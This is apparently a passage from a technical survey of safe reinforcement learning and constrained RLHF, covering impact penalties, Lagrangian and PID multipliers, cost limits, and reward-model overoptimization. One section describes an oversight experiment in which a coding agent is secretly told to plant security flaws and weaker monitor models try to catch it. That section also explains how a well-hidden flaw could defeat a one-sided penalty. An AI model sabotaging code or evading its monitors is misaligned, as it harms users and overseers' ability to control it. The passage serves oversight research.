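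### Is a gain in ability safe?

A decrease-only penalty rests on the assumption that gaining options is harmless. That holds in the vase example, where the agent gains a state people want, one with an unbroken vase. In the off-switch example, the agent gains the ability to continue, but its designers lose the ability to correct it. The measure of the agent's options rises in both cases, so the penalty doesn't distinguish them.

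*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, not those of the people around it. Its proposed method instead limits harm to the person in the agent's care, and this limit takes priority over the agent's other objectives.

Penalizing gains also has a benefit beyond the off switch. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that an agent that has to keep its abilities steady has a reason not to amass power or improve itself. A designer worried only about power could penalize gains alone, but the agent would then face no penalty for breaking the vase.

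The absolute form also discourages useful change, as Krakovna and colleagues concede. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide. A two-sided penalty on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would discourage the capture, while a hinge that counts only increases would not. In their other example, the problem is what the penalty measures, and neither form fixes it. If the penalty counts the mass of waste compared with an idle plant, the system will prefer a little toxic waste to a lot of harmless oxygen. A running plant always releases more than an idle one, so the hinge and the absolute value give the same penalty.

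Later work has used both forms. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only actions with negative effects, which suits an agent whose measured values already separate good outcomes from bad ones. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) kept the absolute form and tested AUP with a single random auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. This is evidence for using a penalty, but it doesn't compare the two forms.

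### Calibrating the weight during use

If the weight is too high, the penalty keeps the agent from doing its task. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, an agent with a weight λ above 1 never reached its goal, because ending the episode makes every auxiliary goal unattainable and the penalty then exceeds the reward of 1. A common remedy is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights can be so narrow that a single reduction turns an idle agent into an unsafe one.

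Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In their method, a strong model gives each available action a a utility U(a), and several weaker models, the overseers, give it scores qᵢ(a). One action, a₀, is a cautious default. The system picks the action with the highest value of

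U(a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

This is the AUP penalty with overseers' scores in place of attainable rewards. After each action the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01. Nine harmless actions therefore cancel the increase from one harmful action, which holds the rate of harm near one in ten.

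The rule comes from conformal decision theory, a family of methods that control long-run error rates without assumptions about how the data arise. Let λ̄ be a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default, and suppose the default is always harmless. Then after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting weight. If λ̄ is 0.9, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the bound is 0.10 above the target after 100 actions and 0.01 above it after 1,000. It limits the average only, so it offers little protection against a rare catastrophe.

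The update to λ resembles the one for an inequality's learned multiplier, which must not go negative. The general algorithm doesn't stop λ at zero, so a long harmless stretch can make it negative, and the penalty then rewards the agent for departing from the default. Overman and Bayati added a floor at zero in their coding experiments.

They tested the method on two text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps each.

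| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed close to the targets in both games. The 15% target reduced reward by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising* but did not reduce it in *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

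Overman and Bayati also gave a coding agent 300 real software problems and, about half the time, secretly told it to plant a security flaw in its most thorough solution. Without oversight, 55.0% of the chosen solutions were flawed and 29.0% passed the project's tests. With ten weaker overseers and a target of 10%, 9.7% were flawed and 15.3% passed. When the default, the least thorough solution, was always chosen, none were flawed and 12.0% passed, so recovering most of the lost performance meant accepting higher rates of sabotage.

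In a gridworld with changing seasons, an agent with the adjustable penalty weight earned a reward of 70, while one with AUP's fixed weight earned 62. Their rates of harm were nearly equal, at 22.9% and 22.5%. The adjustable weight fell in winter, when there was less to damage.

All of these experiments used the absolute form. Suppose ten overseers give the default solution 0.6 for safety. A solution they all score at 0.3 gets a penalty of 3, and so does one they all score at 0.9. A hinge, max(qᵢ(a₀) − qᵢ(a), 0), would give the higher-scoring solution no penalty. The closest thing to a one-sided alternative in the experiments was a majority vote, which accepts a solution if most overseers score it above an adjustable threshold. When the rate of attempted sabotage jumped from 20% to 80%, the vote let through 18.2% flawed solutions and the penalty 6.1%, against a target of 5%. But the vote's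 threshold also adapted more slowly, which is enough to explain the gap.

However, the hinge would weaken the guarantee. The proof requires every action except the default to have a penalty above zero, so that a large enough λ always forces the system back to the default. With a hinge, an action that every overseer scores at least as high as the default has no penalty at any λ. If a capable agent hides a flaw well enough to earn such scores, raising λ cannot stop it. With the absolute form, raising λ can stop it, but this also blocks solutions that really are safer, because the overseers give them the same scores as the flawed ones.

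## Cost limits in safe reinforcement learning

Overman and Bayati's adjustable weight holds a rate of harm near a target. Safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn reward without doing too much damage, uses a similar rule to enforce a limit on cost. Its standard problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. A CMDP adds a cost for each step, such as 1 whenever a robot touches a hazard, and a limit d:

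maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over an episode, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost. The limit applies to the average cost, so an agent whose costs over four episodes are 0, 0, 0 and 100 meets a limit of 25. The next section covers the same problem for single responses from language models.

### Why the limit is one-sided

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which sets a limit on cost, as the standard way to state safety requirements. The usual alternative subtracts a fixed penalty for cost from the reward. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior. If it is too large, the agent may learn nothing, and a designer can't tell in advance which will happen. With a limit, the designer doesn't have to guess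 the right penalty. The limit is one-sided because once cost is low enough, reducing it further usually doesn't improve safety. For example, if a machine part can take 25 knocks a shift, reducing the number from 20 to 15 makes no difference.

Below the limit d, the constraint has no effect on how much cost the agent incurs, so that depends on the reward. If the quickest route to the goal passes through hazards, the agent takes it often enough to bring its expected cost up to d. If a safe route is just as quick, the agent incurs no cost.

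Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much more reward agents can get when a higher cost is allowed. They trained agents with 25 different fixed penalties on each of eight simulated robot tasks and plotted total reward against cost. In a task that involves moving in a circle, reward rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and hardly at all after that. Under a limit of 25, one agent in this task got a reward of 45.16 at a cost of 4.75, and another got 46.10 at a cost of 23.37. Reward increased much more with cost in a task that involves pressing buttons, where one agent got 0.47 at a cost of 7.78 and another got 5.59 at a cost of 26.73.

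### The Lagrangian update

The most common algorithm learns the multiplier during training. The multiplier is λ here, because it acts as the weight on the cost. It usually starts at or near zero, and each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs to estimate J_C.
2. Update the multiplier with a step size η: λ ← max(λ + η(J_C − d), 0).
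3. Change the policy to increase (J − λJ_C)/(1 + λ). The division keeps a large λ from causing an excessively large step.

With a limit of 25, a step size of 0.01 and a starting multiplier of 0, five rounds might go as follows:

| Cost | Cost minus limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.10 |
| 15 | −10 | 0 |

If the sixth batch also has a cost of 15, the sum is −0.10 and the rule sets it to zero. Without that rule, the agent would earn a bonus for every hazard it touched.

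The multiplier λ is at its highest just as the agent meets the cost limit of 25, and it is still 0.10 at a cost of 20. The algorithm therefore keeps pushing the cost down after the agent has satisfied the constraint, even though the constraint is one-sided. Once λ is back at zero, nothing stops the reward from pushing the cost up until it passes 25, and λ must then build up again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows a simulated robot whose cost and multiplier cycled like this throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind.

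The earlier example with a task loss of ½(x − 2)² and a limit of x ≤ 0 shows when this happens. Suppose x moves continuously down the gradient of ½(x − 2)² + λx while λ changes at a rate of ηx. As long as λ is above zero, x obeys

x″ + x′ + ηx = 0

where x′ is its speed and x″ its acceleration. This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction, and it oscillates if η is greater than 0.25, which means that the multiplier is learning too fast relative to the model. The friction comes from the curvature of the task loss. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, analyze a simple problem with no curvature and find that ordinary updates spiral outward. In its smallest version, with a step size of 0.1, every step ends about 0.5% farther from the solution.

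### PID control of the multiplier

The Lagrangian update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. Many industrial controllers combine it with a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to the error's rate of change. Stooke and colleagues applied this combination, known as PID control, to the multiplier. After each batch, their algorithm computes

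Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(I + Δ, 0)

∂ = max(J_C − previous J_C, 0)

λ = max(K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂, 0)

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strengths of the three terms. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule reduces to the Lagrangian update, with K_I in place of η.

When the cost settles exactly at the limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so only the integral term can maintain a steady penalty. The integral I needs its own floor at zero, separate from the floor on λ. Without it, ten batches with a cost of 15 would lower I to −100, and ten batches with a cost of 35 would then pass before the integral term could add any penalty. Engineers call this safeguard anti-windup. *SPPID* (2026) uses it for inequality constraints but not for equality constraints, whose multipliers can take either sign.

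The proportional term keeps its sign, so it adds to the multiplier above the limit and subtracts from it below. With K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.02, the five costs in the table give multipliers of 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0 and 0. The push begins harder and ends at a cost of 20 instead of 15. In the spring equation, this term adds friction:

x″ + (1 + K_P)x′ + K_I x = 0

With K_P = 1, x oscillates only if K_I is above 1. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that combining proportional and integral control leads to the same solutions as combining a learned multiplier with a squared penalty. For an inequality, the multiplier and penalty together stop pushing once the measured quantity is λ/c below the limit, where c is the penalty's weight. With λ = 0.10 and c = 0.02, this happens at 5 below the limit, which matches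 the cost of 20 in the example. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien also show that a larger K_P damps oscillations but can make the problem badly scaled, which slows training.

The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost rises but never lowers it when the cost falls, because the algorithm sets ∂ to zero in that case. Suppose K_D = 0.05 and the cost drops from 35 to 30. Without this rule, the term would subtract 0.25 and cancel the whole multiplier while the cost was still 5 above the limit.

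However, the derivative term can act below the limit. If the cost rises from 15 to 20 while I is zero, the proportional term contributes −0.10 and the derivative term 0.25, so λ is 0.15 even though the cost is still below the limit. Stooke and colleagues consider this useful because a slower approach to the limit helps people who are monitoring the system. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) keeps the same clipped derivative term.

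Clipping in the wrong place changes how the controller behaves. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) observed in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* that I grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, so they replaced the sum with a weighted average. Their equation moves I a fraction w of the way toward Δ, up or down. But their printed algorithm clips the change at zero, with I ← I + w max(Δ − I, 0), so I can rise but never fall.

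### Results in Safety Gym and since

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals among hazards. With the plain Lagrangian update, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. A proportional gain of 0.25 or 1 removed most of the oscillation for a four-legged robot with a limit of 50. It also reduced total violations in all four environments they studied closely, over a wide range of the integral gain K_I. Raising K_I to 0.1 without a proportional term also smoothed the cost, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot received less reward. Adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. These were the best results on the benchmark in 2020.

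Later results are more mixed. Spoor and colleagues compared the plain update with PID control on their eight tasks, at two limits each, with ten runs per setting. The plain update's average cost met the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, and PID control's in 9. In a navigation task with a limit of 10, PID control ended with a cost of 27.47 and the plain update with 9.06. But for a four-legged robot with a speed restriction and a limit of 25, PID control met the limit at 18.60 while the plain update exceeded it at 27.75. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with no derivative term and a proportional gain of 0.0001, so these results are weak evidence of how a well-tuned controller would perform. Tuning also becomes harder with several constraints. In *LOCU* (2026), only a narrow range of gains kept the costs fairly steady near their limits.

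*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and gradually falls to d. The method also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from disturbances such as noise, and corrects for it. On a task where a simulated race car drives to goals, the cost was above the limit for 81% of training with the plain update, 72% with PID control and 47% with the new method. In a separate test, removing the moving target raised the method's violation rate from 33% to 65%. The derivative term is not clipped, so the multiplier drops if the cost falls faster than planned. The method still needs tuning, since changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%.

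Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify a flaw in solving for the best multiplier after every batch. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero when the cost is below the limit, d, and the largest allowed value when the cost is above it, so the multiplier flips between the two. Their method, SDLA, adds a squared term that makes the change gradual. It also adds a second average of the cost, weighted toward the episodes that did best after the penalty, and starts pushing the cost down when the sum of the two averages exceeds d. If every episode has the same cost, this starts when that cost exceeds half the limit.

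On the four-legged robot, SDLA cut the share of training updates above the limit from 38.7% to 6.7%, and the final reward hardly changed (3,200 against 3,206). A similar method with a fixed threshold at half the limit exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates. Starting early may therefore explain part of the improvement, but not all of it.

### Trust regions, barriers and hinges

Other methods, such as constrained policy optimization (CPO), don't use a slowly learned multiplier. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the best predicted reward among those that have a predicted cost within d and a small KL divergence from the current policy. The limit on divergence defines a trust region, which restricts change in every direction but only for one update at a time, so it doesn't keep the agent near its starting point. In theory, every policy during training should come close to satisfying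 the cost limit. In practice, Ray and colleagues found that CPO did worse than Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that it failed to meet a limit of 25 on both of the tasks they tried. Each update also takes longer because CPO tests smaller and smaller steps until one is acceptable.

Interior-point methods add a log barrier to the reward. The barrier keeps the solution slightly short of the best one, and its strength needs tuning. These methods also usually assume that the agent starts within its cost limit, but Stooke and colleagues warn that a randomly initialized agent may not.

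P3O takes PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, and adds a hinge on the predicted excess cost. Yu and colleagues compared it with other versions of PPO on HASARD, which has six first-person game tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. The table shows in how many settings each version's average cost met the budget, and its reward on the hardest level of one task, Remedy Rush.

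| Method | Treatment of cost | Within budget | Worst cost, relative to budget | Reward, Remedy Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 11 of 18 | 4.8 times | 0.01 |
| PPOLag | Plain multiplier | 3 of 18 | 1.9 times | 8.02 |
| PPOPID | PID multiplier | 9 of 18 | 1.05 times | 13.51 |
| P3O | Hinge | 10 of 18 | 8.6 times | 14.29 |
| PPO-SDLA | Early, gradual multiplier | 18 of 18 | 0.93 times | 26.21 |

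The fixed penalty failed in both ways that Ray and colleagues describe. It left the agent almost idle in Remedy Rush and let it go nearly five times over budget in another task. PID control missed half the budgets, but never by more than 5%. The hinge did well in all but a few tasks. In one of these, its cost was far above the budget at every level, probably because its weight was smaller than the multiplier that task required. Yu and colleagues took the other methods' results from archived runs, so the comparison with their own method is not perfectly matched.

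Each approach can fail if its settings are poorly chosen. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a software library, warns that a high starting multiplier or learning rate can lead to low reward, while low values can lead to violations of the cost limit. PID control adds more settings. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate, and too large a derivative gain makes it react to noise. The right gains also depend on the scale of the rewards, so Stooke and colleagues scale the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. With this correction, multiplying or dividing the rewards by ten made little difference to how well one set of gains worked.

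### Holding the cost at a target

An equality constraint, J_C = d, makes sense only when too little cost is also a fault. For example, if the cost is the share of cases that an automated system refers to a human reviewer, too many referrals waste the reviewer's time and too few let errors through. If the acceptable range is wide, two one-sided limits with separate multipliers are better than an equality, because neither multiplier acts inside the range. A lower limit could also have flagged the idle agent in Remedy Rush, whose cost was 0.02. However, a minimum reward would be a more direct test and wouldn't encourage the agent to touch hazards.

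A developer can make the Lagrangian update enforce an equality by removing the multiplier's floor at zero. With a target of 25 and a cost that stays at 15, the multiplier λ falls by 0.10 per batch, and the agent receives a growing bonus for causing cost. After ten batches, λ reaches −1 and the factor 1/(1 + λ) in the policy update becomes infinite, so the developer has to change that factor too.

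The experiments above all used upper limits, so we have to infer how an equality constraint would affect reward and stability. An equality can't raise the best attainable reward, because every policy that meets it also meets the upper limit. The two constraints allow the same best reward when the best policy under the upper limit uses the whole budget. Otherwise, the equality makes the agent cause extra cost without gaining reward. In Yu and colleagues' tests on a simulated running robot with a cost limit of 25, the algorithm FOCOPS earned a reward of 2,965 at a cost of 2.37, and SDLA earned 3,027 at a cost of 19.81. An equality would have forced FOCOPS to raise its cost about tenfold, and SDLA's result suggests that this would have increased its reward by only about 2%.

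An equality also exposes the multiplier to noise for longer. In the example with a = −2, where the task alone keeps x below the limit, the inequality's multiplier falls to zero and stays there unless an estimate of x is above the limit. The equality needs a multiplier of −2 to hold x at zero, and every error in the estimate, high or low, changes that multiplier and therefore the model.

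## Reward and cost models for language models: averages, single responses and exact targets

A limit on average cost suits a machine part that wears out slowly, because light use on one shift offsets heavy use on another. It suits a chatbot less well, because a cautious answer to one user doesn't undo a harmful answer to another. Developers still use average limits for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score new responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses separate preferences to train a reward model, which scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is, with costs above 0 counting as unsafe. The constraint originally covered every possible response, but that is hard to guarantee, so the final version limits only the average cost. A learned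 multiplier enforces the limit, as in the robot tasks.

### Safety compensation

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows how a limit on average cost can permit an unsafe response. Suppose a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0, although the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" because the safe response's negative cost offsets the unsafe response's positive cost.

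A hinge can come after the averaging or before it. Both versions are one-sided, but they give different penalties:

| Penalty | Costs −10 and +5 | Costs −20 and +5 | Costs −20 and +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge on the average cost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of a hinge on each response | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

In the middle column, the model has become more cautious on the first prompt, perhaps by refusing a borderline request more firmly. Under the average limit, this extra caution allows a much more harmful response to the second prompt, as in the last column. An average limit can therefore encourage overcorrection while tolerating harm. With a hinge on each response, extra caution on one prompt can't offset harm on another, because any cost below 0 counts as 0.

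Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer. Training with a hinge on each response reduced the number of unsafe responses.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

Their algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), repeats four steps:

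1. Generate a response to each prompt in a batch and score its reward R and cost C.
2. Split the batch into safe responses, with C ≤ 0, and unsafe ones.
3. Update the policy to increase L_R on the safe responses and (L_R − λL_C)/(1 + λ) on the unsafe ones. L_R and L_C are PPO's estimates of how the update will affect reward and cost.
4. Raise the penalty weight: λ ← min(λ + α × average of max(C, 0), λ_max), where α is a step size.

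The split in step 2 serves the same purpose as the hinge. PPO trains on advantages, which compare a response with the average, so an unsafe response can still have a negative cost advantage. Applying the hinge to the advantage would miss such a response, so RePO checks the raw cost instead.

In RePO, the weight λ never falls, because the average in step 4 cannot be negative. With α = 0.1, costs of −10 and +5 raise λ by 0.25. A later batch in which one response in a hundred has a cost of 5 and the rest are safe still raises it by 0.005. Safe RLHF's multiplier would fall in both cases, provided the average cost is below the limit. RePO's λ stops rising only when every response in the batch is safe or λ reaches its cap. As λ grows, the update for unsafe responses comes to depend almost entirely on cost, and helpfulness mainly affects the update for safe responses.

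The usual theory of learned multipliers assumes that some policy lies strictly inside the limit. An average of hinges can't be less than 0, so no policy can lie strictly inside a limit of 0. Peng and colleagues therefore don't regard λ as a Lagrange multiplier.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2 3B:

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
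|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF brought Alpaca's average cost far below the limit of 0, yet the cost model still classified 9.42% of Alpaca's responses as unsafe. RePO reduced that share to 3.92%. The same cost model was used in training, so GPT-4's evaluations are more independent evidence. GPT-4 classified many more responses as unsafe under both methods, but RePO's advantage was larger.

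RePO also made both models slightly more helpful, while Safe RLHF made them less helpful. Less excess caution could explain this difference, but the cost scores don't show that RePO's responses were less cautious overall, because its average costs were lower than Safe RLHF's.

The comparison changes more than the hinge, although Peng and colleagues treat it as an ablation of the hinge. RePO's weight also keeps rising when Safe RLHF's multiplier would fall, and the Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF was a public release from that method's developers, not a matched run. Training both versions with the same fixed weight would isolate the effect of the hinge's position.

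### A hinge on the average

Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), the fixed-weight method of Pandit and colleagues, applies its hinge to the average cost. This allows safety compensation, but less than Safe RLHF allows, because CS-RLHF's costs lie between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.1, nine responses with a cost of 0 are needed to offset one with a cost of 1, and greater caution cannot reduce a response's cost below 0.

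Pandit and colleagues chose the average because they expected a limit on every response to make training brittle, since each update would depend on the worst violation. RePO avoids this problem by averaging the hinges instead of taking the largest. Pandit and colleagues do apply a hinge to each response after training, when their system picks the best of ten candidate answers. More than 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

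In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59.5% for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. But CS-RLHF also replaced the cost model, so these results don't isolate the effect of the hinge.

The choice of cost model may matter a great deal. Safe RLHF trains its cost model partly on comparisons, which can push the cost of a harmless response above 0 just because other responses were safer. Pandit and colleagues instead trained a classifier on labels of safe and unsafe. It classified 786 of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF as safe, and human experts agreed that 714 of those were safe. Safe RLHF's own cost model classified only 94 of the 1,000 as safe. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the same cost model accepted over 90%, so the rate of false alarms seems to depend heavily on the prompts.

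Such errors could be especially harmful with a hinge on each response, because it penalizes every false alarm, even one that many low scores would outweigh in an average. In RePO, each false alarm also raises λ for the rest of training.

### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

Other methods capture more about the spread of costs than an average does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the limit on average cost but adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets it. The guarantee protects against errors in estimating the average but not against safety compensation.

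Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy. They line up the two sets of costs from lowest to highest and compare them at each rank, or quantile, q:

average over q of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) ≥ κ

Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) are the costs at rank q for the reference and for the policy being trained. The hinge is positive where the policy being trained has the lower cost, and the constraint requires an average improvement of at least κ.

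This hinge counts improvements but ignores deterioration. Suppose the reference's costs are −2 and 5 and the new policy's are −10 and 6. The hinged improvements are 8 and 0, which average 4, so the policy meets a requirement of κ = 4 even though its worst response has become more harmful. The opposite hinge, max(Q_π(q) − Q_ref(q), 0), would be 0 and 1, reflecting the deterioration. Adding the two hinges gives a two-sided measure, the average distance between the distributions, which treats improvement and deterioration alike.

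Chittepu and colleagues' method can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the highest costs. In their tests, it produced less harmful responses than Safe RLHF and remained competitive in helpfulness. These results support the method as a whole, but the constraint alone doesn't rule out a worse tail of high-cost responses.

### Rewards with an exact target

A one-sided limit on cost assumes that a lower cost does no harm. Reward scores often need limits on both sides, because a reward model only estimates what people want, and training can eventually raise the score by exploiting the model's errors. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the score at which text quality peaks. Above that point, higher scores go with worse text.

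They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's wording matched a line a person had written. The other measured whether the model's line had the same intent as the person's, such as asking a question. They measured quality by averaging several other scores for wording and variety. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell.

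The two rewards are correlated, so the best value of one depends on the other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface that predicts quality from both rewards and took its peak as the targets, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These worked better than targets found for each reward separately. They then compared four ways to use them:

| Method | What training maximizes | Condition on each reward |
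|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | At least its target |
| All-PPO | A combination of the rewards | At most its target |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Exactly its target |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the squared distances from the targets | None, since the distances are the objective |

Closeness here means a small KL divergence from the starting model. PPO-SAT needs fixed weights for its two distances, while the other methods learn their weights during training.

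When a constraint requires a reward to be at least its target, the multiplier on that reward can fall toward zero once the reward reaches the target. The reward may then keep rising, because training is still raising the other reward and the two are correlated. An exact target keeps the multiplier active both above and below the target, though this may make training harder.

Moskovitz and colleagues put bounds on the learned weights, 0 to 1 for inequalities and −1 to 1 for equalities. With two rewards, the policy learns from

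(2 − w₁ − w₂)A₀ + w₁A₁ + w₂A₂

where A₀ is the advantage for closeness to the starting model, A₁ and A₂ are the advantages for the rewards, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. If the first reward overshoots under an exact target, w₁ can fall to −0.5, so training pushes that reward down and puts more weight on closeness. Under an inequality, w₁ can only fall toward 0. Closeness may still pull the reward back, but nothing pushes directly against it.

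The results matched the argument about drift. μ-PPO went past the intent target, All-PPO stayed below both targets, and ξ-PPO approximately hit them. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO produced the best text, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that μ-PPO's overshoot may explain part of the difference. The two methods have the same objective and targets, so comparing them is close to a direct comparison of a one-sided and a two-sided constraint, although the bounds on their weights also differ.

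All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods, probably because it was less stable. In one run, its multipliers and rewards swung widely throughout training. Averaging over several runs can hide such swings. But All-PPO also maximizes the rewards it limits, so its result doesn't show that limits from above are unstable in general. ξ-PPO was steadier than ordinary PPO with fixed reward weights when both trained for three times the planned number of steps.

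Exact targets depend on accurate estimates. When Moskovitz and colleagues set ξ-PPO's targets 10% too low, quality improved faster at first but leveled off sooner. Targets 10% too high pushed the rewards past their useful range and gave worse text. Finding the targets took several training runs, though a search that adjusted them during a single run also gave good results. The measure of quality is another limitation, because no one rated the text and the researchers chose a measure that would fall when training overused the two rewards.

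A later test on a larger model was less favorable. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained Alpaca-7B with small reward models and measured quality with a stronger one. One method they tested was a constrained version of PPO that keeps the reward below a proxy point. The reward stayed near its threshold, but quality continued to change, and the learned multiplier made training less stable. Holding the score steady doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior stays the same, because very different responses can have the same score.

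Dai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. They compared new responses with the original model's, using both the small reward model and the stronger one. The two reward models agreed in 75.91% of cases when the new responses used only familiar word choices, and in 58.10% when they did not. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to unfamiliar choices and leaves the values of familiar ones unchanged. It reached the highest quality of the methods they tested, without a target for the reward.

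### Reliable and unreliable scores

A target can also come from the model's own performance on an easier version of a task. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, pair two kinds of prompt about the same request. One kind, the anchor, has an answer that a program can check, as a multiple-choice question does. The other is open-ended, so another model has to judge the response, which is less reliable than a program's check. They aim to make the model behave equally well on both.

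Let Rₐ be the risk on the anchor and Rₒ the risk on the open-ended prompt, where risk is the negative of the average reward. An existing method, V-REx, penalizes the squared gap. For two prompts, the loss is

½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4)(Rₐ − Rₒ)²

With g = Rₒ − Rₐ, its gradient is

½(1 − λg)∇Rₐ + ½(1 + λg)∇Rₒ

When the model does better on the anchor, g is positive. If λg is greater than 1, the coefficient of ∇Rₐ is negative, so this part of the update raises the anchor's risk. The penalty then closes the gap partly by making the model worse at the anchor, the task with reliable scores. If λg is between 0 and 1, the penalty only slows improvement on the anchor.

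Wang and colleagues' method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), uses a stop-gradient, written sg, to treat the anchor's risk as a constant within the penalty:

½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + λ(Rₒ − sg[Rₐ])²

The gradient becomes

½∇Rₐ + (½ + 2λg)∇Rₒ

The coefficient of ∇Rₐ is now always ½, so the penalty never pushes directly against the anchor. The anchor's risk can still change, because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt.

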